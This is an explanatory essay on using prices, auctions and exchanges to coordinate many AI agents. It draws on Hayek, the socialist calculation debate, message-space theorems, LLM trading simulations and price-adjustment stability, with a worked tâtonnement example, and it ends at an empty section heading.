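# Prices and Markets as a Way to Coordinate Large Populations of AI Agents

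## Hayek's argument about prices and the question it raises for AI agents

Market-based coordination uses prices, auctions and payments, instead of a manager or committee, to decide who does what and who gets what. National economies rely on it heavily. Economists and computer scientists now ask whether it could also coordinate large populations of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools, send messages or spend money. A company can run a great many such agents at once, and it needs to prevent two of them from rewriting the same file, or trivial tasks from taking up scarce hardware while urgent work waits.

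The classic case for prices comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let many people adjust to one another even though nobody gathers all their knowledge in one place. Economists who write about AI still start from this article eighty years later.

### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek began by setting aside the problem that many economists of his day were working on. If one mind knew everything that people want and every means of supplying it, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. The rate at which one material can replace another at the margin would have to be the same in every use, because otherwise two users could swap materials and both be better off. Suppose a cannery could replace a kilo of tin with two kilos of aluminium, while a foundry would need five. The cannery could give the foundry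 a kilo of tin for three kilos of aluminium, and both would gain.

According to Hayek, the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people, and the real economic problem is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with everyday knowledge, such as knowing that a machine stands half idle or that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply. His examples include the shipper who makes a living by filling otherwise empty tramp steamers and the estate agent who knows about little except temporary opportunities.

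Hayek saw two obstacles to reporting all this to a central office. First, compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Second, conditions keep changing, so a planner cannot draw up a plan once and stick to it. Hayek wrote that managers make new arrangements every day in light of things they did not know the day before, and that when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in immediately. He concluded that decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

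Hayek saw that leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" solves only part of the problem, because that person knows little beyond his own surroundings, while almost anything that happens elsewhere might affect what he should do. Hayek therefore asked how much of it he needs to know. A manufacturer doesn't need to know why paper bags have become easier to get than canvas bags, only how much easier, compared with the other things he buys and sells.

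### The tin example

Hayek then asked the reader to imagine that tin has become scarcer, perhaps because someone has found a new use for it or because a mine has closed. He stressed that the cause does not matter. A few people know of the new demand directly and switch tin towards it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, then to the substitutes for those, and to everything that people make from any of them. Most of the people who make these changes know nothing of the original cause and see only that tin costs more, so they use less of it.

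When people use a price as information about how scarce or how wanted something is, economists call it a price signal. Hayek compared people who follow price signals to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. Nobody needs to survey the whole market, as long as each person's limited view overlaps with a neighbour's and the price of tin in one town differs from its price in another by little more than the cost of transport.

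Hayek also observed that even a single mind in full control of a small economy would not work through every consequence each time something changed. It would assign each scarce resource a number summarizing how much depends on it, and use those numbers to adjust quantities. On this view, prices serve the same purpose for a large group of people.

Hayek's claim is more modest than admirers sometimes make it. He said that tin users move in the right direction, but denied that they ever adjust perfectly, and he conceded that the system works less well as prices grow more rigid. His tin example is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, and he largely assumed that each reaction to a price brings the market nearer to order. Bowles, Kirman and Sethi, writing for the economics site VoxEU, accept his picture of prices as messages but dispute that assumption, because a buyer who takes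 a rising price as a sign of coming scarcity may hoard and push the price up further.

### The dispute over socialist planning

Hayek was taking sides in a debate that had gone on for twenty-five years. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, had argued that a socialist state could not make rational economic calculations. Consumer goods could still have prices, because citizens could trade them with each other. But the state would own every mine and machine, so these would never be traded and would have no prices. A central planner, meaning a single decision-maker that collects information and tells everyone in an economy or organisation what to do, would then be unable to tell which of two production methods wasted less. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. As Lange later restated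 it, the board starts from any set of prices, then raises the price of whatever is in excess demand and lowers the price of whatever is in excess supply. Factory managers, in the summary by Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, take these prices as given, choose the cheapest mix of inputs and set output where the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board repeats this until it reaches market clearing, the state in which the amount demanded at the going price equals the amount supplied. Hayek replied that conditions change constantly and that an office cannot adjust prices as quickly as a market can.

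Cottrell and Cockshott set out two rival histories of the socialist calculation debate, which disagree about what was at issue and therefore about who won. Economists after the war held that Mises and Hayek had retreated to the claim that a planner faces too many equations, and that Lange showed how to solve them without writing them down. Hayek's later defenders say Lange addressed the wrong problem, because technologies and tastes keep shifting and the planner cannot even set the equations up.

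Faster computers answer the objection if the only problem is that there are too many equations to solve. Lange drew that conclusion in 1967, writing that one could put the equations on a computer, and "so what's the trouble?" He now thought of the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age, though he admitted that some economies might be too complex for any machine. But faster computers don't help if the numbers come into being only when people bid against one another. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* quotes a newspaper article on AI in which Tupy and Boettke make this argument, saying that a computer cannot collect prices as it would collect facts about the physical world.

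The 1945 article fits the later history better, because Hayek's objection there concerns data that no single mind ever has. But Cottrell and Cockshott have a fair answer to part of that objection. They accept that somebody must experiment with new products and methods, and see no reason why only capitalists could do so, since a planned economy could budget for experiments.

### From tin users to AI agents

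An AI model is a large file of numbers, and anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of it at once. The copies start with the same general knowledge but stop being interchangeable once they begin work. One has read a customer's contract, another has just found that a test fails, and a third is waiting for a slow database. This is knowledge of time and place in Hayek's sense, and the other copies lack it until someone sends it to them.

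Coordination overhead is the messages, time and computation that a group spends on fitting its members' actions together. In open discussion, it grows quickly as the group gets larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, count n(n − 1) links when each of n units deals directly with every other, which makes 90 links for ten agents and 999,000 for a thousand. A vote needs far fewer messages, but nobody can act on the result until the votes are counted. Every voter also has to read enough about the question to form a view, and for an AI agent that reading is computation someone pays for.

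The obvious alternative is an orchestrator, an AI model that splits a task and assigns the parts to other AI agents. A thousand agents then need only a thousand links, one from each agent to the orchestrator. But the orchestrator has the same problem as Hayek's central planner. It must learn everything relevant to the plan from each agent, keep that information current, and decide for all of them. With prices, each agent can instead make its own choice by combining a few prices with what it alone knows. Someone still has to collect the bids and publish the prices, so some overhead remains, and economists have formal results on how small it can be.

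The question would come up even if no engineer chose to build such a system. A Marginal Revolution post predicts that millions of AI agents will buy and sell in ordinary markets, where their trades will help set the prices they respond to. The post adds that more computing power will not make such an economy easier to plan, because each agent must account for others that have become just as capable.

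AI agents differ from Hayek's tin users in two ways that limit the comparison. The first is that an AI agent can often hand over a complete log of its work, whereas a shipper cannot write down everything he knows about half-empty steamers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes it possible for the first time to collect much local knowledge. That weakens the case for leaving decisions to whoever is on the spot, at least where the centre has the capacity to read the logs.

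The other difference is that AI agents don't automatically have a reason to respond to prices. For Hayek, a price both informs people and gives them a reason to act, because a manufacturer who ignores how expensive tin has become loses money. An AI agent loses nothing by overspending unless its designers give it a budget and an objective that makes the budget matter. Hayek stressed that people had stumbled on the price system without designing it, but anyone who sets up an internal market for AI agents has to design a good part of it, including the agents' incentives.

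### Three meanings of acting in concert

People use "act in concert" to mean at least three different things, and whether prices can make AI agents do it depends on which one is meant. The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case in which ten agents each want a graphics processor for the next hour, but there are only six processors.

In one sense, a group acts in concert when resources go where they are worth most. Suppose the price of a processor rises from zero until only six agents still want one. The market clears, and if each agent bids what its task is worth, the six most valuable tasks go ahead. No agent needs to know what the others are working on. Hayek's tin example works the same way, and he explicitly claimed that prices achieve this, though imperfectly. But "worth most" means worth most to those who can pay. Cottrell and Cockshott raise this objection against Mises,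 arguing that if luxury cars earn more profit than simple housing, that does not show that cars are the better use of steel and labour.

Acting in concert can also mean that actions which depend on one another happen together. Suppose two of the ten agents work as a pair, one producing data that the other must process within the same hour. One processor is useless to them without a second. If each agent bids separately, one may win and the other lose, and the winner's hour is wasted. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that one action or good is worth more with another, or worthless without it. The tin users in Hayek's example don't face this problem, because each can save tin alone. Hayek came closest to addressing it in 1937, when, as VoxEU recounts, he defined equilibrium as a set of individual plans that people can carry out without interfering with one another. Plans can meet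 that condition without depending on one another, so neither the definition nor the tin example settles whether prices can coordinate the pair.

The most demanding meaning is that the group pursues one shared end, as a ship's crew or a company does. Hayek denied that a market has a shared end. In 1945 he wrote of ends whose relative importance only the individuals know, and in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982) he counted it as an advantage of markets that people don't need to agree on ends. If one company owns all ten agents, they may well serve a common end, but that end comes from the company, and prices only help ration the processors used to pursue it. The same is true of the single mind Hayek imagined, which directs a small economy using the numbers it has attached to each resource. Ten agents with ten different owners can clear the same market at the same price without a common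 end.

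## How many messages price coordination needs

A thousand AI agents that negotiate directly with one another form 499,500 pairs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's figure is 999,000 links because they count each direction separately. If the agents instead send bids to an exchange that announces a price, they need only 1,000 links, the same number as with an orchestrator. Any central intermediary, whether a planner or a market, therefore cuts the number of links by a factor of about 500.

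The content of the messages and the work left for the centre do differ. Suppose the thousand agents share a pool of processors, and each could use anywhere from 1 to 100 hours. To find the best division in one go, an orchestrator has to learn from every agent what each possible amount is worth to it, which comes to 100,000 numbers. It then has to search for the division with the highest total value. An exchange announces a price per hour, and each agent replies with how many hours it would buy at that price. The exchange only has to add up 1,000 replies and compare the sum with the supply.

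| Arrangement for 1,000 agents | Links | What each agent sends | What the centre works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise negotiation | 499,500 | Offers to as many as 999 others | Nothing, as there is no centre |
| Orchestrator | 1,000 | The value of every amount it might receive (100 numbers) | The best division |
| Exchange | 1,000 | The amount it wants at the current price (1 number per round) | Total demand and the next price to try |

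The exchange will rarely find the right price on the first attempt. Twenty attempts would bring in 20,000 replies, a fifth of what the orchestrator collects, but 200 attempts would bring in twice as many as the orchestrator collects. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had studied with Hayek, noticed this trade-off when he built a formal theory of such procedures. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) quotes his remark that a command system needs a much larger language but finishes after two exchanges of information, while price adjustment "may go on for a long time".

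### The smallest message space

Hurwicz measured a procedure by the size of its message space, which is roughly how many separate numbers a message must contain for everyone to confirm that an outcome is right. Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, gives a small example. Three buyers value a good at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers can supply it for $0, $1 and $2. An oracle who knows all this announces a price of $1.50 and a trade for each person: the $3 and $2 buyers buy, the $0 and $1 sellers sell, and the other two do nothing. Each trader checks only its own part of the announcement. If all six accept, an outsider who knows nobody's valuation can be sure that the market clears. The announcement contains one price and six trades, but purchases must equal sales, so the last trade follows from the others and only six numbers are needed.

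The same count works for any number of agents n and goods l. Hurwicz and Marschak (2003), in *Comparing finite mechanisms*, describe a market message as a proposed trade for each trader, plus a price for every good except the numeraire, the good in which traders quote all the other prices. The total comes out as follows:

- There are l − 1 prices.
- Each agent's trades in the goods other than the numeraire add n(l − 1) numbers. What the agent pays or receives in the numeraire follows from the prices.
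- Purchases and sales of each good must balance, so the last agent's trades follow from everyone else's. That removes l − 1 numbers.

This leaves n(l − 1) numbers in the message. Albrecht's six traders deal in two goods, counting money, so their message contains 6 × 1 = 6 numbers. If a thousand AI agents trade processor time, memory, storage and network capacity for money, then l = 5 and the message contains 4,000 numbers, or four per agent, however complicated each agent's work is.

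Mount and Reiter (1974) proved that no procedure can reliably reach efficient outcomes with a smaller message space than the competitive market's. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one agent without hurting another. Jordan (1982) proved that the competitive market is the only procedure that achieves this minimum while leaving no participant worse off than before trading. Guthmann and Albrecht (2020), in *On the Informational Efficiency of Markets*, treat these theorems as the precise version of Hayek's claim that the users of tin need to know very little.

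The theorems cover classical convex economies, where agents can divide goods as finely as they like and there are no increasing returns, so the cost per unit never falls as output grows. The basic version also rules out externalities, where one agent's activity helps or harms another without any trade between them. Later work extended the results to some economies with externalities and shared goods. AI workloads break all three conditions fairly often. An agent can't use half a software licence, batching queries lowers a model's cost per query, and one agent's change to a shared file can break another agent's test.

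The count also depends on ruling out messages that pack two numbers into one. Interleaving the digits of 0.19 and 0.99, for example, gives 0.1999, which the receiver can separate again. Mount and Reiter excluded such tricks by requiring messages to vary smoothly with circumstances. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, give a practical reason to exclude them: a small error in a packed message causes a huge error in its meaning. If 0.1999 arrives as 0.2000, the second number changes from 0.99 to 0. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he finds most appealing, but fails under others. Computers send finite strings of bits in any case, and in *Finite allocation mechanisms* (2003) Hurwicz and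 Marschak obtained similar results on the market's advantage over full reporting for procedures with finitely many messages.

Much of this literature also assumes that agents follow the designer's rules. Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, suggests thinking of an organisation's members as robots that reliably do so. That may be a reasonable description of a thousand well-programmed agents owned by one company, but not of agents with different owners, who may gain by misreporting what they want. Reichelstein and Reiter (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, calculated how much larger the message space must be to ensure that no agent gains by changing its own message. The addition is roughly l/(n − 1) for n agents and l goods, which is far less than one extra number for a thousand agents and five goods. Self-interest therefore hardly affects the minimum message size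 in large markets, but designing rules that achieve that minimum is a separate problem.

### From checking a price to finding one

In Albrecht's example, the oracle already knows the right price and the traders only confirm it, but a real exchange has no oracle. Guthmann and Albrecht consider this a serious gap, because the theorems measure how efficiently prices convey information in a model that leaves out how prices form.

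*Market Microstructure and Informational Complexity* (2026) considers two ways of trading. In the first, buyers and sellers search for one another and bargain, so each buyer needs to know the price it would agree with each seller. With k buyers and k sellers, that makes k² prices. For 500 of each, that is 250,000 prices, whereas the competitive market needs 1,000 numbers. The disadvantage grows without limit as the market gets larger, even if search costs are close to zero and the resulting trades are nearly the same as in the competitive market. In the second, traders deal with a market maker, an intermediary that posts one price at which it buys and a slightly higher one at which it sells. This needs only one more number per good than the competitive minimum. The paper presents this as a reason to have organised markets if traders can handle only so much information.

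Dobzinski and colleagues asked how much it helps to communicate in several rounds. In their simpler model there are n players and n items, and each player wants any one item from a private list. The aim is to give as many players as possible something they want. They first let each player send one short message to a planner, who must then assign the items. With 1,000 players, a 10-bit message is just long enough to name one item, and their formula then implies that no fixed rule for writing and reading such messages can guarantee more than about an eighth of the best possible number of matches. The guarantee is low because players with long lists may all name the same few items, and the planner can't know what else they would have accepted.

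They then let the players bid over several rounds, with all prices starting at zero. In every round, each player without an item asks for one that would give it the most profit at current prices, choosing at random if there are several. Each requested item goes to one of the players who asked for it, and its price rises by a small step. Any player whose item is taken this way rejoins the bidding. The messages are as short as before, but the outcome now comes, on average, as close to the best as the designer likes, though getting closer takes more rounds. For a given closeness, the number of rounds in their guarantee grows with the logarithm of n, so a million players need about twice as many as a thousand.

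This result supports Hayek only up to a point. Dobzinski and colleagues treat planning as a single round of reports, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a planner who communicates over several rounds, as Lange proposed, can simulate a market and do equally well on information. Albrecht similarly writes that the best a planner can hope for is to copy the market, and then asks what use the planner is. In a system of AI agents, a planner may still be useful because an orchestrator can do more than allocate resources. It gets the same saving in messages as an exchange if it asks short questions over several rounds, but not if it demands a full report from every agent at the start.

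### Goods that are worth more together

The small message space depends on having one price per good, which can fail when agents need particular combinations of goods. Suppose a company has one processor, one database connection and one test server to allocate for the next hour. The first agent needs the processor and the database connection, and would pay $12 for the pair. The second needs the database connection and the test server, the third needs the processor and the test server, and each would pay $10 for its pair. One item without the other is worth nothing to any of them. Only one agent can go ahead, since any two of them need the same item, and it should be the first because it would pay the most.

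No set of separate prices produces that result. If the first agent wins, nobody uses the test server, so its price falls to zero. The second agent will then stay out only if the database costs at least $10, and the third only if the processor does. The first agent would then have to pay at least $20 for a pair worth $12 to it, so it would stay out too. A price of $11 for any pair solves the problem at once, because only the first agent will pay it.

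Economists call a combination of items a bundle. Three items make seven bundles: three single items, three pairs and the full set. In general, L items make 2^L − 1 bundles, because each item is either in or out and the empty bundle doesn't count. Thirty items make more than a billion. Nisan and Segal proved that when bundles can have any values, a procedure that always finds the best allocation must in the worst case reveal at least one price for every bundle.

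The proof starts from agents who have exchanged enough messages to be certain that a proposed allocation is the best. Each agent's price for an alternative allocation is the largest gain from switching to it that is consistent with what the agent has said. This amount behaves like a price because the agent cannot gain more than that from the switch. For any alternative, these prices cannot add up to more than zero across all the agents. If they did, every agent's true gain might be that large, and the alternative would then be better than the proposed allocation. So anyone who has enough information to be sure of the best allocation can also calculate prices that support it.

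The second step is to work out how many prices are needed. Nisan and Segal consider two agents whose valuations offset each other, so that every way of dividing the items between them has the same total value. A slight change in what one agent would pay for a single bundle could then change which division is best, so the messages must specify the value of every bundle, which takes as much information as describing one agent's complete preferences.

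Using an orchestrator does not avoid this bound, which applies to every procedure even if all the agents tell the truth. Nisan and Segal wrote that a billion numbers were beyond any human or machine, which is no longer true of machines. At four bytes each, the numbers take up about 4.3 gigabytes, which a fast connection can transmit in seconds. Working out the numbers is now harder than sending them. At one second per bundle, an AI agent would need 34 years to value every bundle that can be made from 30 items, and each further item doubles the time.

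Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always reduce the communication needed. An auctioneer with two bidders can sell all the items as a single lot and be sure of at least half the best possible value. Nisan and Segal proved that any better guarantee requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 40 items, it requires at least 16 gigabytes, which they calculated would take 164 years of continuous typing.

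These are worst cases, and Nisan and Segal do not conclude that auctions for bundles are useless. They recommend that designers look for kinds of preference that keep the problem small, and they identify several:

- **Substitutes.** If a rise in the price of one item never makes an agent want less of another, then one price per item is enough, or 30 prices for 30 items.
- **Diminishing returns.** If each item adds less the more an agent already has, the exact answer can still require exponential communication. But a simple procedure gives the items out one at a time to whichever agent reports the largest gain, and this secures at least half the best value. With 1,000 agents and 30 items it takes 30,000 numbers.
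- **Identical items.** If agents care only how many items they get, they can come close to the best allocation with very short messages. Two agents that need two identical processors or none fall into this group, provided they bid as one.

Many AI agents will also know exactly which bundle they need. Such an agent can state the bundle and its value in one short message, so the number of messages is not the obstacle for these tasks. The difficult part is the centre's job, because it has to choose the most valuable set of bids that don't overlap rather than just add up replies. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large case of this problem quickly, but Nisan and Segal reported in 2006 that software could already find the best solution for up to hundreds of items and a nearly best one for thousands.

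### Two simulations with language-model agents

The theorems assume traders who know what they want and calculate correctly. The economist Imas and the technology writer Krishnan simulated an economy to see what happens when the traders are large language models, the kind of AI model behind most current agents. Every agent started with a good of its own and wanted a different one. Each agent took one action per round and succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

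In the first version the agents could only barter, and two agents can swap directly only if each has what the other wants. If one agent wants the second's good, the second wants the third's, and the third wants the first's, somebody has to accept an unwanted good and pass it on. This worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Adding a central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs, which are promises to pay later, helped less than Imas and Krishnan had expected, and the IOUs never turned into money. The models said in conversation that money was the sensible solution, but they did not create it. When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100%.

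The planner's poor result reflects the particular planner in this simulation and is only weak evidence against planning. All the agents got what they wanted on the exchange, so an allocation that satisfied everyone existed. A short program with a list of what each agent held and wanted could have found it immediately.

The exchange result is also limited evidence about prices, because they stayed fixed throughout the run with eight agents, in which the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23. Supply was enough to satisfy everyone, so there was no shortage for prices to signal. The agents benefited instead from a common unit, which let them sell to one trader and buy from another, and from a central place that matched orders. Even the reduction in messages is small at this size, as eight agents form only 28 pairs. It becomes large with more agents, because Imas and Krishnan found that the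 exchange's work grew in proportion to the number of agents, while the number of pairs grows roughly with its square.

Theory also supports a common unit. With 100 goods and no money, there are 4,950 pairs of goods, each with its own exchange rate. If one of the goods serves as money, there are only 99 prices. *Money as Minimal Complexity* (Dubey, Sahi and Shubik, 2015) compares ways of arranging exchange by how long it takes to turn one good into another and how much information a trader needs to determine the rate. With more than three goods, exactly three arrangements are minimal, meaning that no other is at least as good on both counts. In one, every good trades for money. In another, every good trades directly for every other, and in the third, the goods form a ring. Money is therefore one good solution among three, and its drawback is that a trader has to sell before it can buy.

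It is less clear why the language models didn't invent money, since much simpler programs had learned to use it decades earlier. *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent, 1990) simulated traders that adjusted their rules according to how well those rules had worked. The traders learned to use certain goods as money, accepting them in order to pass them on. One plausible explanation is that money becomes useful to each trader only once others accept it. Traders that learn over many rounds can discover that others do, but an agent that only knows the theory has no reason to be the first to accept it.

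The second simulation, from Krishnan and Imas's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* in Strange Loop Canon, modeled customers looking for contractors. Price alone cannot settle this kind of trade because the customer and the contractor each have to accept the other, whereas a seller of oranges doesn't care who buys them. Each customer had hidden preferences, represented by six weights on qualities that contractors might have. The platform learned about these preferences from either a standard form or free text, and then either let customers contact contractors one by one or matched the two sides itself. Language models improved the matches, mainly because they extracted more from the free text than a rule-based program did. Asking follow-up questions added little. Central matching did better when each contact took a lot of attention, because it needed fewer contacts, but individual search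 could do better when each contact took little.

Once every customer had an AI agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. The increase in requests explains only part of the fall in the response rate. If contractors had kept answering as many requests as before, the share would have fallen to about 10%. Instead, they answered only about a fifth as many as before. The agents made requests easier for customers to send, but contractors still had to do the work of reading them.

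Adding an exchange with money recovered most of the lost welfare, because agents could use prices to signal how strongly they wanted a match, and not every customer had to contact every contractor. This is better evidence for prices than the barter simulation, because contractors' attention was scarce and the prices helped to show who valued it most. A platform could instead limit each customer to a few requests, or do the matching itself, which worked well in the same simulation when attention was scarce. A limit would treat an urgent repair and an idle enquiry alike, while a price lets the customer with the urgent repair pay to go first, if they have the money.

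## How prices adjust and how long it takes

An exchange has to find a price before a thousand AI agents can act on it. It usually does this by the trial and error that Lange proposed for his planning board. It announces a price, adds up the demands, raises or lowers the price, and repeats. Economists call this tâtonnement, French for groping. The process can take a few rounds, take thousands, or never finish, depending on the market and the size of the price changes.

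### A worked example

Suppose some AI agents share C units of computing capacity, and an agent that gets x units values them at w log x. The logarithm means that each doubling of x is worth the same to the agent, and w measures how much it needs capacity. If a unit costs p, the agent chooses x to maximise

w log x − p x.

One more unit adds w/x to the value and p to the cost, so the agent buys until w/x = p. It therefore demands x = w/p units and spends w at any price. If W is the sum of all the w's, total demand is W/p, and the market clears when this equals C, at a price of W/C.

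Take three agents with w = 10, 20 and 30, and 12 units of capacity. The clearing price is 60/12 = 5, and the agents get 2, 4 and 6 units. The exchange doesn't know the w's, so it starts from a guess of 4 and applies this rule:

new price = old price + step size × (demand − supply).

At a price of 4, the agents want 15 units, three more than are available. The table shows what happens next with a small step size and with a large one.

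| Round | Price, step size 0.2 | Demand | Price, step size 1 | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 15.0 | 4.00 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 13.0 | 7.00 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 4.81 | 12.5 | 3.57 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 4.90 | 12.2 | 8.37 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 12.1 | 3.54 | 17.0 |

With a step size of 0.2, the price is within 0.01 of the clearing price after seven rounds. With a step size of 1, it ends up alternating between about 3.55 and 8.45 instead of converging, so the exchange is 4.9 units short in one round and leaves 4.9 units idle in the next.

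The price settles only if the step size is below about 0.83. Near the clearing price, a small price increase cuts demand by W/p² = 60/25 = 2.4 times the increase. Each round therefore multiplies a small price error by 1 − 2.4s, where s is the step size. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so s must be below 2/2.4, or about 0.83. A step size of 0.2 gives a factor of 0.52, so the error roughly halves each round. A step size of 1 gives −1.4, so the error changes sign and grows by 40% each round.

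In general the limit is 2W/C², and an operator who knew W could simply calculate the price. The limit also shrinks as the market grows: with twice as many agents and twice the capacity, it falls to 0.42. A step size that works in a small test can therefore fail in a large deployment. Changing the price by a percentage avoids this:

new price = old price × (1 + k × (demand − supply) / supply).

In the example, the new price simplifies to old price + k × (5 − old price), which converges to 5 for any k between 0 and 2, however many agents there are. The simplification depends on every agent spending a fixed sum, but some very large systems also set prices by responding to the percentage gap.

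### Systems that already run this way

Internet senders share the capacity of cables and routers without negotiating. Under the usual protocol, TCP, a computer gradually raises its sending rate while its data gets through and cuts it sharply when data goes missing, which is a sign of congestion. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that generalised versions of this scheme work like a market in which the congestion signals act as prices. In their model, a sender's rate x rises or falls in proportion to w − px, where p is the strength of the signal along its route. The rate stops changing when x = w/p, the demand in the worked example.

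Kelly and his co-authors proved that the rates settle by finding a single quantity that keeps rising until the system reaches its best allocation. With equal w's, that allocation is proportionally fair, meaning that switching to any other feasible division would cause percentage losses that total at least as much as the percentage gains. Nobody deliberates or pays anything. Senders comply because their software is written to follow the signal, and a sender that ignored it could take more than its share. In a later review, Kelly expected that software acting on users' behalf would blur the line between the engineering problem of keeping a network stable and the economic problem of sharing it.

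Ethereum, a public blockchain whose computers process transactions in batches called blocks, charges real money for computing work. It measures the work in each transaction in units called gas and sets a price per unit, the base fee. Under *EIP-1559*, the proposal that introduced this fee, the software compares the gas used in the last block with a target and changes the fee by an eighth of the percentage difference, which is the percentage rule above with k = 1/8. Paradigm's *Analysis of EIP-1559* describes the original design, which sets a target of 10 million gas per block and a ceiling of 20 million, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the block's producer, so that producers have no reason to fill blocks with junk transactions.

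The cap makes the fee predictable from one block to the next but slow to catch up with a large jump in demand. It takes six full blocks in a row to double the fee and 20 to raise it tenfold. A participant in the proposal's discussion thread also complained that block fullness oscillated. Alloy, a software library for Ethereum, still uses the divisor of 8 in 2026. Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, raised its divisor to 125 in February 2026, according to its *Configuration Changelog*, so each block now moves its fee much less for the same percentage gap.

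Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, tested a similar rule on simulated search-and-rescue teams that share a radio link. Once a second, the base station broadcasts an 8-bit price, which it raises when the agents request more capacity than it has. Each agent sends a message only if the message is worth more to the team than the cost of delivering it. In the rescue task, this used less of the link than well-tuned periodic reports did. In the search task, the advantage was significant only at the largest link capacity they tested. They also tried having every agent report all its options to the base station so that it could choose the best combination, but the reports used more capacity than the better choices saved.

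### Economies whose prices never settle

The worked example has only one price. With several resources, even an exchange that adjusts its prices in tiny steps can fail to reach equilibrium. Herbert Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) gives the classic example. In its simplest economy, three consumers each own one unit of a different good. Each wants equal amounts of their own good and one other: the first wants the second's, the second wants the third's, and the third wants the first's.

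The same economy could arise among AI agents. Agent A owns one unit of processor time and needs processor time and memory in equal amounts. Agent B owns one unit of memory and needs memory and bandwidth, and agent C owns one unit of bandwidth and needs bandwidth and processor time, also in equal amounts. The market clears when all three prices are equal. Suppose instead that processor time costs 2 and the others cost 1 each. Agent A can sell its unit for 2 and buy two-thirds of a unit of each good it needs. Agent B can afford half a unit of each of its goods, and agent C a third. Total demand for processor time is exactly one unit, so its price stays the same. Demand for memory is 7/6, so its price rises, and demand for bandwidth is 5/6, so its price falls. The higher price of memory makes agent B richer, so it buys more bandwidth, and the shortage moves from one good to the next in a cycle.

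Scarf proved that the prices in his three-good market never settle if they start unequal. When each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. The market clears only when the three prices are equal, and for a given sum of squares, equal prices give the largest product. Unequal starting prices have a smaller product, which never changes, so the prices can never become equal.

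The cycle also appears when people trade freely. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which people traded the goods in Scarf's economy in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post offers and a trade takes place when a bid and an offer meet. Average prices circled in the direction the theory predicted, and converged in the versions of the economy where it predicted convergence.

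Scarf thought instability was probably common, but he also suggested that real consumers might not want goods in such varied and rigid combinations. AI agents may well want them, since a program that needs one processor and a fixed amount of memory can't make up for missing memory with a second processor. But his example also depends on the agents getting their income from what they sell. If a company gives each agent the same fixed budget instead, a higher price for processor time no longer makes agent A richer. Agent A can buy fewer pairs, so it wants less memory as well as less processor time. Prices then settle if each adjustment is small enough, which is a good reason for a company to give its agents budgets instead of letting them trade resources they own.

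Prices also settle when all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good increases demand for the others. According to *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (2023), a step-by-step version then gets close to market clearing in a number of rounds that grows only moderately with market size. But it may never reach the exact price. If many agents regard two processors as interchangeable, they all switch to whichever is slightly cheaper, its price rises, and they all switch back. Smaller steps keep the prices within a narrower band but take more rounds. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) proves a bound for this kind of market under which cutting the squared error tenfold takes somewhat more than ten times as many rounds. In the worked example, with a step size of 0.2, the same cut takes about two extra rounds.

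A different adjustment rule can avoid Scarf's cycle. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium could be unstable under one rule and stable under another. But rules that reliably converge need much more information. One such rule, which resembles Newton's method for solving equations, uses the excess demand for every good and how each excess demand responds to each price. If 99 goods trade for money, that makes 99 excess demands and 9,801 responses. Simon and Saari (1978), in *Effective Price Mechanisms*, proved that no reliably convergent rule can use substantially less information. Saari (1985), in *Iterative Price Mechanisms*, showed that any step-by-step rule that uses only finitely many facts about total excess demand will fail in some economy, even if there are just two goods.

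These theorems apply to rules that must work in every possible economy, but a company running an internal market can choose budgets and goods for which a simple rule works. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) has a more hopeful result for markets in which agents trade after every round instead of waiting for the final price. It gives conditions under which any combination of prices and holdings that a repeated double auction keeps returning to clears the market. The theorem gives no upper limit on the number of rounds this takes.

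### The work of computing a clearing price

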